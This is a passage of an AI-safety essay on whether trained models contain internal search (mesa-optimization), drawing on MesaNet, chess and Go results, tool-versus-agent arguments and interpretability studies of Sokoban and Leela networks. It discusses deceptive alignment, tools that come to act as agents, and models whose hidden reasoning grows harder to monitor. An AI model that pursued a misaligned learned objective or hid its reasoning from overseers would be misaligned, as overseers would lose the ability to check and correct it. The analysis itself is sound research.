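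*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains why the match was so close. It proves that, for a single layer of linear attention trained on linear regression data, the weights that minimize the loss carry out one step of gradient descent.

These networks were trained specifically to solve regression problems. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language models by training transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. The sequences came from simulated physical systems in which each state determines the next by a fixed rule, which varied between sequences. To fit the rule, a network needs pairs of consecutive states, but its input contains only one state at a time. The theory therefore predicts that early layers will copy the previous state alongside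 the current one. The researchers tested this with a probe, a small classifier or predictor trained on a network's activations, which could recover item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at item 50. When the system was only partly visible, so that more history was needed, the probe could recover items from further back.

The 2023 paper calls the mechanism a mesa-optimizer, citing the 2019 definition, because training produced it and nobody built it in. Its conclusions are limited to the synthetic settings it studied. The 2022 paper presents its account as probably only part of how in-context learning works in full-sized models. So there is good evidence that training can produce an optimization algorithm inside a forward pass, but much weaker evidence that large language models depend on one.

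In a newer architecture no such evidence is needed, because the optimization is part of the design. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replaced attention with a layer that finds the best-fitting linear rule for everything it has read so far, instead of taking one step towards it. For single numbers the solution is

w = Σ y_i x_i ÷ (Σ x_i² + λ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the fit stable. The difference becomes clear when a third point, (3, 6), joins the earlier two. The sum Σ y_i x_i rises to 28, so a single gradient step with η = 0.2 overshoots to w = 5.6. The new layer divides 28 by 14 (leaving λ aside) and stays at 2.

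In the full model the numbers become vectors and matrices, and each layer runs a standard iterative solver, usually for 30 steps per token. The solver can also stop once the answer is accurate enough, which cuts the average to about nine steps with no loss in performance. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a billion-parameter version on 50 billion tokens of text. On average it predicted text as well as an ordinary transformer of the same size. It was worse at recalling details from its input, scoring 41.8 per cent on those tests against the transformer's 52.3.

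MesaNet is therefore a working language model that solves optimization problems in every layer, for every token. The objective is explicit, since the layer is defined as whatever minimizes it. MesaNet therefore fails a condition that excludes "any optimization", Hubinger's wording for microscope AI. It is hard to say what danger rejecting it would avert. The layer's options are regression weights, and it scores them by how well they fit text the model has already read. None of these options is an action the model could take, and the score does not depend on what happens next.

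Whether a procedure counts as internal search has to depend on what it searches over, not on where it came from. The danger described in 2019 comes from a learned objective. A model with a built-in planning algorithm and a goal supplied by training would be at least as worrying as one that had learned both. The broad wording therefore can't be defended on the grounds that people designed the solver, even though the MesaNet paper notes that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers.

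### Wording the condition

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, drew the necessary distinction soon after it appeared. *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) separates systems that solve an optimization problem from systems that optimize their environment. A program that finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and limits is an optimizer only in the first sense. A simple learning agent that looks up its next action in a table runs no optimization algorithm, but it can still be an optimizer in the second sense because it reliably changes its surroundings in some direction. Skalse thought that arguments about AI risk often switch from one sense to the other without explaining how a powerful solver would come to act on the world.

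Some readers answered that the line is not sharp, because every program runs on a physical machine and affects its surroundings. One imagined a very capable predictor that works out that its operations can influence the data it will receive, and begins to choose predictions for their effects. Skalse replied that a computer that solves equations very fast still differs from one that solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. That seems right, and the difference that matters for the condition is that the second computer compares options partly by what happens to the machine and its surroundings.

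Skalse's second sense is behavioural, so it can't serve as the condition by itself. A commenter offered a structural counterpart, defining an agent as an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. The table applies this definition and three of the earlier ones to five systems. Several verdicts are inferred from a definition, not stated by the person who proposed it.

| System | Searches for a high score on an explicit objective (2019) | Returns to a target when disturbed (Flint) | Optimizes directly (Millidge) | Searches over its own actions |
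|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | Only together with something it steers | No, amortised | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, together with the room | No, it follows a fixed rule | No |
| Least-squares layer | Yes, read literally | Depends on the solver | Yes | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Yes, often with learned estimates | Yes, within the game |
| Person | Disputed | Yes | Some of the time | Some of the time |

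The verdicts in Flint's column depend on the surroundings. A table that lists the correct turn for every square of a maze will bring a robot to the exit from anywhere, so robot, table and maze together form an optimizing system, although the table alone is only stored data. The verdict on the least-squares layer depends on how the solver is programmed. A solver that rechecks its error at every step will recover if someone changes its current estimate, while a direct formula has no estimate to change. Only the last column excludes the least-squares layer from internal search while still counting the planning that people do.

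The most defensible wording builds on that column and adds what the objections require:

*A model fails if a computation inside it considers more than one thing the model could do, works out what each would lead to, and uses the comparison to settle what the model does, in any share of cases large enough to matter.*

This wording does not mention an explicit or consistent objective, because a human-like planner may not have one. "Considers" has to include partial plans, subgoals and whole groups of options that the model rules out together. Otherwise, the definition would miss the kinds of search that Kees and Janus describe. The final clause comes from the prison example.

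Some cases remain a matter of judgement. The Q-learning agent passes if "works out" means looking ahead at run time, and fails if recalling a learned estimate is enough. The second reading would exclude much of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the first is more practical, though it would accept models that have memorized the results of extensive planning. The missile also passes if it steers by formula. A network that predicts a chess player's next move by comparing where several moves lead would fail, even though its only task is prediction. This is harsh, but it fits the concern that such a network could use the same process to choose its own actions.

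The narrower wording also gives up some protection. The commenter who proposed the definition of an agent thought that deceptive alignment probably requires a search over actions, so banning that search would still exclude it. But any search with a misaligned objective is enough for a model to do well in training while optimizing for the wrong thing. The commenter also expected that training would often produce a mere solver first and turn it into an agent later. A developer who allows solvers must rely on inspection to notice that change, with less of a buffer than a ban on all optimization would provide.

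## What capability would be lost without search

A condition that excludes search may exclude useful models. Hubinger's requirement of performance competitiveness limits how much capability developers can give up. On some tasks they would lose none. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, where a few fixed rules are enough for perfect play, so training need not produce a model that searches. They expected that such rules would not be enough for chess, Go or action in the real world.

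### Why training might favour search

The argument measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining options. Performing at a given level in an environment takes a minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by selecting rules that work in every situation, or the trained model can supply them at run time by searching for an answer to the current situation.

The 2019 paper turns this into a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits in total. It uses f(x) of them to build a model that can do x bits of searching for itself, and spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

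(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

bits of optimization. To see how this behaves, take P = 1,000 and f(x) = 20x (these numbers are invented). With 10 kinds of situation, a model that does no searching gets 100 bits for each, while a model that puts the whole budget into search gets only 50. With 100 kinds of situation, the model without search gets 10 bits for each and the searching model still gets 50. Search pays off here as soon as there are more than 20 kinds of situation.

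The paper's other reason to expect search is compression, as in the maze example. Compression should help most when one method works for many situations that differ in their details, such as chess positions. It doesn't help a network that has to learn random labels, because there is no method to find.

The forum version of these arguments, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, drew several objections. The toy model assumes that search is about equally hard to learn however varied the environment is, but one commenter pointed out that a good search needs a lot of knowledge about its domain. Another commenter questioned the model's assumption that situations have nothing in common, noting that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text.

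Another objection was that search generalizes well only if the model can identify its options, predict where each would lead and judge how good that outcome would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, had the rules of the game built in, so it could simulate every move perfectly. The developers of the best programs for the video games Dota and StarCraft had no such simulator and did not build in a search.

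The commenter who raised this issue thought that a large enough collection of learned heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Someone else offered a game as a counterexample. Two players take turns adding an "A" or a "B" to a string, and after each turn a program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled version with no pattern that anyone can exploit. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 after ten turns. No rule of thumb helps, but a search can go through all 1,024 lines of play. A table of answers would also work, since players have to choose in only 1,023 positions, but it would fail in a one-player version that starts from a random string.

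The first commenter agreed that the claim fails for the hashing game and that "realistic" still needed a definition. So some problems require search, but it is still unclear how many useful problems resemble this game.

### Go and chess without the tree search

Researchers have measured the value of search most carefully in board games, although the main results are several years old. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, also combines tree search with learning, but uses a single network to give each move a probability and estimate who will win.

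In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also let the network play alone, always choosing the move with the highest probability. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. The network alone reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With tree search and five seconds per move, the same network reached 5,185. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of winning, or odds of 3 to 1, so a lead of 2,130 points would mean odds of more than 100,000 to 1 if the scale held that far.

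Even the network's own strength came from search. During training, the program ran a search in every position, and gradient descent moved the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured. The improved network then made the search better, which produced better moves to train on. A condition on the finished model does not forbid this, because the search is part of the training procedure. A developer who also gave up search during training could expect to lose more capability.

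The gap is smaller in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the resulting estimates, about 15 billion in total. Their program uses the transformer to rate each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating. Few of the positions in its games occur in the training data, so memorization cannot explain its results.

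The table shows its results in a tournament against other programs and on 10,000 chess puzzles. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, each appear with and without tree search.

| Player | Explicit search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
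| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 440 points to the better of Leela's two networks and 478 to AlphaZero's. The transformer finished 412 points below the Stockfish setting that produced its training data. These are clear losses, but the players without search are still very strong. In fast games on the website Lichess, the transformer earned a rating of 2895 against human opponents, which is grandmaster level.

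That rating somewhat overstates the transformer's strength. Against other programs on Lichess, it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on, that the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and that the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs. The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans and never deliver checkmate. The researchers let Stockfish, which uses search, choose among the top moves in such positions, so the transformer did not play entirely without search.

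A more serious difficulty is that the network may have learned to search even if the program around it does no explicit search. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer may learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers. When they varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters fixed, the share of puzzles solved rose from 54.7 per cent with two layers to 81.3 per cent with 16, and then stopped rising. This is consistent with search, but also with any other calculation that takes several steps.

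In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a simple network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. If so, the transformer's success is evidence of hidden search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's newer BT4 network plays at grandmaster level from a single forward pass, so the same reasoning applies to it. Researchers have also found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's networks. The figures in the table therefore measure only the capability lost by removing the visible search. A network that met the condition, with no search in its activations either, might play considerably worse.

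### Replacing search with training

A developer can make up for a lack of search by training for longer. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards of up to 9×9 cells, then had them play with search trees of different sizes. On the largest board, a tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in search compute at the same playing strength.

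At that rate, replacing a tree of 512 positions with a single position would take about 200 times as much training. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model will be used, because training happens once but the program has to search again for every move. Increasing training compute ten-fold adds nine times the original amount and cuts total search compute by fourteen-fifteenths. This reduces overall compute only if search would otherwise have used at least roughly ten times the original training compute.

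Jones had expected run-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute. To explain the result, Jones suggested that a search has to optimize for only one position, while training has to optimize for all the positions that might come up. This explanation fits the 2019 argument.

The exchange rate is encouraging for anyone who wants to do without search, but it comes from a small game that programs can play perfectly after about three hours of training on one graphics card. It may not hold in open-ended work, where new situations keep appearing. Longer training may also produce a network that searches internally, which would only move the search from a program that people can read into weights that they can't.

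### Search that people can see

The condition still allows two kinds of search, because people can inspect both. A model can write out several candidate answers in its chain of thought and compare them there, or ordinary software can run the search and call a neural network for suggestions and scores, as in AlphaGo Zero. Because the network supplies the scores, what the search aims for is partly learned, but people wrote the search procedure and can record every branch it explores.

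Written reasoning helps with many of the tasks for which people might want search. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested nine models on mathematics, calendar planning, navigation, spatial reasoning and NP-hard problems, a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. It found that models can do better on all these tasks by working through the problem step by step in text. A ban that covered only hidden search would leave this benefit in place.

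However, the amount that models can do without writing anything down has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the researchers gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes or so. The best model tested earlier had managed problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

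If the ban undid the whole advance from six minutes to 40, the difficulty of the problems models can solve without writing would fall by a factor of about seven. This rough estimate may be too high, because much of the hidden work is probably recall and calculation, with no comparison of options, or too low, if the six-minute models already depended on hidden search. Either way, a model could write out many of the steps it was no longer allowed to do silently. For steps that can be put into words, the main drawback would be longer, slower and more expensive answers.

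Some skills are harder to put into words than others. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) contrasts DeepMind's small chess transformer, which reaches grandmaster level without writing anything, with language models that reason in text. As far as its authors knew in April 2026, none of those language models had reached competition level in chess. If the small transformer does search internally, a ban would remove an ability that written reasoning had not yet replaced. The condition could therefore sacrifice little ability in mathematics but a great deal in tasks that depend on fast judgement of complicated positions.

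### Prediction that requires problem-solving

Ruling out search could also limit microscope AI, in which people study a pure predictor and never let it act, because accurate prediction may itself require search. One objection to microscope AI gives the example of predicting how Apple's share price will move on the day it presents a new iPhone, when the outcome depends on whether its engineers have solved some technical problem. A sufficiently powerful predictor might look for solutions itself to judge how likely the engineers were to find one. The same would apply to predicting scientific discoveries, lawsuits or military campaigns.

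A predictor can often do well without internal search. Financial analysts, for example, forecast phone launches without designing the phones. They look at how often a company has met its deadlines and how hard similar problems were in the past. Internal search would matter when there is no such evidence, for instance when nobody has tried anything similar. People would also learn most from a predictor in those cases, so banning internal search would take away some of its most valuable forecasts.

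The usual reply is that a predictor could use optimization and still be passive towards the world. It would search for a phone design only to estimate a probability, and none of its goals would depend on whether the phone was built. That seems possible, and it is a good reason to think such a model could be safe. But accepting such a model gives up the original condition for microscope AI, that the model performs no optimization at all.

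Accepting a predictor that solves engineering problems is also hard to reconcile with the narrower wording. An inspector who rejects a network for comparing a chess player's possible moves would, to be consistent, have to reject this predictor too. Inspectors who accept it have to show that its search affects only its estimates of what others will do.

### Tools and agents

A related debate is whether AI systems that only give advice can compete with systems that act. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool, like Google Maps. Google Maps scores several routes and shows the user the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

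Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose this competition for two reasons. The economic reason is that people slow things down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, the human players contributed a great deal at first, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

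The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to do next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients of a fixed-size trial. Gwern also argues that agents can never be worse than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool where acting is useless and beat it where acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn which case it is in.

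Some argue instead that tools and agents will specialize. They think that training a large model to predict static data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, and that developers will build agents that rely on such a predictor for most of their capability. Today's commercial agents do rely on large models trained first on text, but developers then train those models further by reinforcement learning, so each side can cite current practice as evidence.

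Gwern's argument is mainly about autonomy, and a system can have either autonomy or search without the other. Google Maps searches but doesn't act, while a Q-learning agent can act on stored estimates without looking ahead. Gwern also counts attention as an action, because it lets a network choose which parts of its input to process, and nobody would reject a model for that. So we can't use the loss from banning agents to estimate the loss from banning hidden search. The competitive pressure still applies, because customers will have a reason to prefer developers who allow hidden search if it makes models faster or better.

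Keeping a system as a tool doesn't avoid the danger that the condition addresses either. Gwern expects intelligent tools to contain their own search processes and planners. *Tools want to become agents* describes how a search for advice to give a person could come to include actions the tool itself could take. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective. The best plan may then be to let the tool act as an agent.

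### World models without planning

Another argument is that any agent good enough to be useful must have learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions in an environment it can observe completely. The environment has a finite number of states, and fixed probabilities determine where each action leads. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is: n is the largest number of successive subgoals it can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If an action leads to a certain state with true probability p, it is possible to work out an estimate of p from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

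√( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an outcome has a probability of one half, an agent that handles 51 subgoals as well as possible reveals that probability to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent reveals it just as accurately if it can handle 101 subgoals.

The proof works like offering people bets to find out what they believe. An experimenter gives the agent a choice between two goals it can't pursue together, and its first action shows which one is more achievable. The experimenter narrows down the probability by repeating this with different pairs of goals. The method requires no access to the agent's weights and doesn't depend on how the agent was trained.

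Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents, agents that see only part of their environment, and agents and environments with some randomness.

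One important exception is an agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its next action. Such an agent need not contain a world model. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic, but Hubinger uses the term in a different sense.

The theorem doesn't show that capable agents must plan, so it doesn't rule out a capable agent that meets the condition. Richens and colleagues explicitly say that it establishes the existence of a world model, not its use for planning. An enormous table with the best action for every situation and goal would do no search, but it would satisfy the theorem because its entries would reveal how the environment works. No real agent could store such a table for a complicated world, but that is a practical argument about compression, which the theorem doesn't settle.

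An accurate world model is most of what a planner needs. Richens and colleagues point out that such a model makes it possible to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal without further contact with the environment. A capable agent that met the no-search condition would still contain this model, and its users or the agent itself could write a fairly short search program to use it.

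## Finding search in game-playing networks

A network's good play doesn't show whether it is searching in its activations or has learned a very good collection of rules of thumb. Researchers have come closest to an answer with two networks, a small one that solves the puzzle game Sokoban and a larger one from the chess program Leela Chess Zero.

### A network with no planner built in

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may be lost. Researchers often use the game to study planning because a bad push may cause trouble only many moves later.

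In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on up to 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes. They used model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards alone and is given neither a model of the game's rules nor a planning algorithm. A network gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step, and no part of the reward was for planning.

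Their best all-round design was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one move to the next. It has three layers, and each stores its memory as a stack of grids that line up with the board. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times (each run is called a tick), so a move gets nine layers of computation in sequence, plus the memory carried over from earlier moves.

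After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A design with a built-in component for simulating the future solved 84 per cent, and one modelled on a standard planning algorithm solved 56 per cent. The network had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

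Guez and colleagues took all this as evidence of planning because they defined planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. For a condition that rules out internal search, the answer has to depend on how the network imitates the planner. A network could do better with extra time because it searches further, or because its rules of thumb give better answers when it applies them repeatedly.

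### Reading a plan with a probe

Two groups trained their own copies of the network and examined their internals. The method is easiest to follow in Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which starts with a guess about what a plan might consist of. For each square on the board, the network might represent whether a box will later be pushed off that square and, if so, in which direction. The possible values are up, down, left, right and never.

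The right answers depend on the network's future moves, so they can't be filled in while the game is in progress. The researchers let the network play 3,000 levels, recorded its activations at each step, and worked out the answers afterwards from the moves it had made. They then trained a probe to predict each answer from the activations recorded earlier, and tested it on another 1,000 levels.

The probe is deliberately simple. In any one layer, the network's memory has 32 numbers for each square. The probe multiplies them by 32 weights to get a score for "up", by another 32 to get a score for "down", and so on, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. That makes 160 weights in total. A small invented example has two activations instead of 32:

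- The activations for a square are (2, 1).
- The probe's weights for "right" are (1, 0), so "right" scores 2×1 + 1×0 = 2.
- Its weights for "up" are (−1, 2), so "up" scores 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0.
- The probe predicts that a box will leave this square to the right.

The probe could also predict correctly by working out the solution itself from the positions of the boxes. To test for this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the activations, and it did far worse. They also gave the original probe the activations of the eight surrounding squares, which hardly helped. The network therefore seems to store its plan for a square at the matching position in its memory.

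*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used similar probes on hard levels. It scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a probe that always answered "never" would be right about most squares. The probe for boxes scored 86.4 per cent, and the one for the agent's own path 72.3 per cent. The box probe could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

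### Changing the plan

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might never use it. A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

The probe's weights show what change to make. In the invented example, adding the weights for "up" to the activations turns (2, 1) into (1, 3). The score for "up" is now 1×(−1) + 3×2 = 5, and the score for "right" has dropped to 1. If the network reads its plan from the same pattern as the probe, it should now push the box up.

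Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had to walk the long way and 200 in which it had to push a box the long way. As a control, they added random patterns of about the same size.

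| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect is large, especially in the third layer, but the levels were easy and hand-made. Each set of 200 levels consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations, and results for the random patterns varied widely between trials.

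Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 by changing single steps of the plan on difficult levels. Their box probe redirected the box in 49.3 per cent of cases. Some attempts failed because the new direction would have made the level unsolvable, and the network did not follow it. When they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the rate rose to 82.5 per cent. The figures for the agent's path were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent, which suggests that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go and works out the agent's path from that.

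### What the network does with extra time

Bush and colleagues also used the probes to study the network while it stood still. They held it in place for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 levels. The plan they read from its activations matched its later behaviour more closely as the ticks passed. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the point when these plan representations became clear.

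In the 2024 study, waiting six extra steps raised the network's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 per cent. On the levels it solved only when it waited, it had otherwise pushed its first box about four steps too early. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network had learned to delay some irreversible pushes by first walking in a circle. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. When they trained a version that could stand still for a slightly smaller penalty than walking, it replaced some of the circling with standing still.

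A plan that improves with time could come from search, but a plan can also improve without any comparison of alternatives. Bush and colleagues examined how individual plans developed and saw paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and stopped the agent from reaching the other side of the box. Within a few ticks, the plan had changed to a longer route that worked. This looks like evaluation, but the examples were selected and don't show what caused the change.

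In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. The extra time a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. They acknowledged that the network might search in a different way.

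### The algorithm in the weights

A year later, most of the same group published a much more detailed account of the same trained network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that they no longer needed probes, because much of the plan was directly visible. Each of the three layers has 32 grids of activations, called channels, and the researchers inspected all 96 by hand. In a typical "box right" channel, a high number at a square means that a box there will be pushed to the right.

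The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold the planned movements of boxes, the agent or both. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover the more distant future, so the network can plan for one box to cross a square now and another to cross it in a different direction later. Of the other 37 channels, 16 mark things such as targets or the next action, and the researchers could not identify a meaning for the remaining 21.

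To check this classification, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels does not fully explain this difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3 per cent. They also edited channels on 10,000 recorded moves to make the network choose a different action. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time for the box channels and 99.7 per cent of the time for the channels that pass the next action to the output.

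The plan grows through small sets of weights called kernels. A kernel computes a new number for each square from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that respond to boxes and targets switch on path channels next to them. For a target, this marks a square from which a box could be pushed onto it.
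2. **Extending.** If "right" is active at one square, a plan extension kernel activates it at the next square along. Some kernels extend paths forwards from boxes, and others extend them backwards from targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so a path usually continues straight ahead until something stops it.
3. **Backtracking.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels that extend paths carry these numbers back along a failed path and erase its last few squares, which gives an alternative the chance to grow.
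4. **Choosing.** Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square. The strongest soon wipes out the others, and the network acts on the path that is left.

Steps 2 and 3 contain part of a model of the game, since the kernels encode where a box ends up after each push and which pushes are impossible. The network learned this model from the rewards.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested backtracking and choosing separately. In one large level, the network extended a path back from the target until it hit a wall, then retracted it and found another way round. When the researchers changed the negative numbers at the wall to positive ones, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had collapsed after the number at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that number positive prevented the collapse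 in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9 per cent for the short-range ones, where negative numbers also have other functions. To test choosing, they gave the network two equally good routes. Normally one route disappeared within a couple of steps, but both stayed active when the researchers deleted the connections through which the two directions suppress each other.

This is strong evidence of search, and it came from a network in which the group had found no search the year before. The network develops several partial plans, follows their consequences, abandons those that fail and chooses between those that remain. The account still doesn't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another and back, or why a tiny, irrelevant change to the level sometimes changes its plan. However, the group trained four more copies from different random starting points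 and found path channels and plan extension kernels in all of them, and the same kind of competition between directions in most.

### Whether the network has an objective of its own

The 2025 paper says it answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network's planning process supports that claim, but its objective is harder to identify. In this version of the game, each step deducted 0.1 points, so a network that planned by expected reward would assign a lower value to a longer route. The path channels contain no such discount. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one normally connects a box with a target first.

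Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two by starting the network with a pair of unfinished plans in its memory. The routes were 13 and seven squares long, and each was missing two squares. The network chose the longer one, losing roughly 0.6 points to the extra steps. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network favours the plan that connects first and most strongly. In ordinary play this is almost always also the plan that earns the most reward, much as red objects coincided with doors in the maze example from 2019.

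The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but nobody found it by reading an objective inside the network. The activations that represent a path also represent how good it is, and the kernels that extend paths contain the preference for short ones. An inspector who looked for a separate scoring function, as the 2019 definition suggests, might pass this network. It fails the condition under the wording proposed earlier, because that wording doesn't depend on an explicit objective.

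### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes Leela's moves, without Leela's tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network. It processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token, so each square has its own activations.

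The researchers started from 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not, since these were the most likely to need calculation. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, something about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

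The main test was activation patching, a causal intervention that needs no probe:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the correct move.
2. Change a detail of the position, such as one piece, so that the correct move no longer works. The researchers chose changes that affected Leela's preference a lot and the weaker network's very little.
3. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
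4. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
5. See how far the probability of the correct move falls.

The results are in log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the network plays the move divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations at the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Among squares other than the changed square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to take 50 per cent down to about 37.

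They then traced how the information travels. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries it from the destination of the third move to that of the first. Deleting this connection, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Stopping these from computing the third move's consequences lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. A probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

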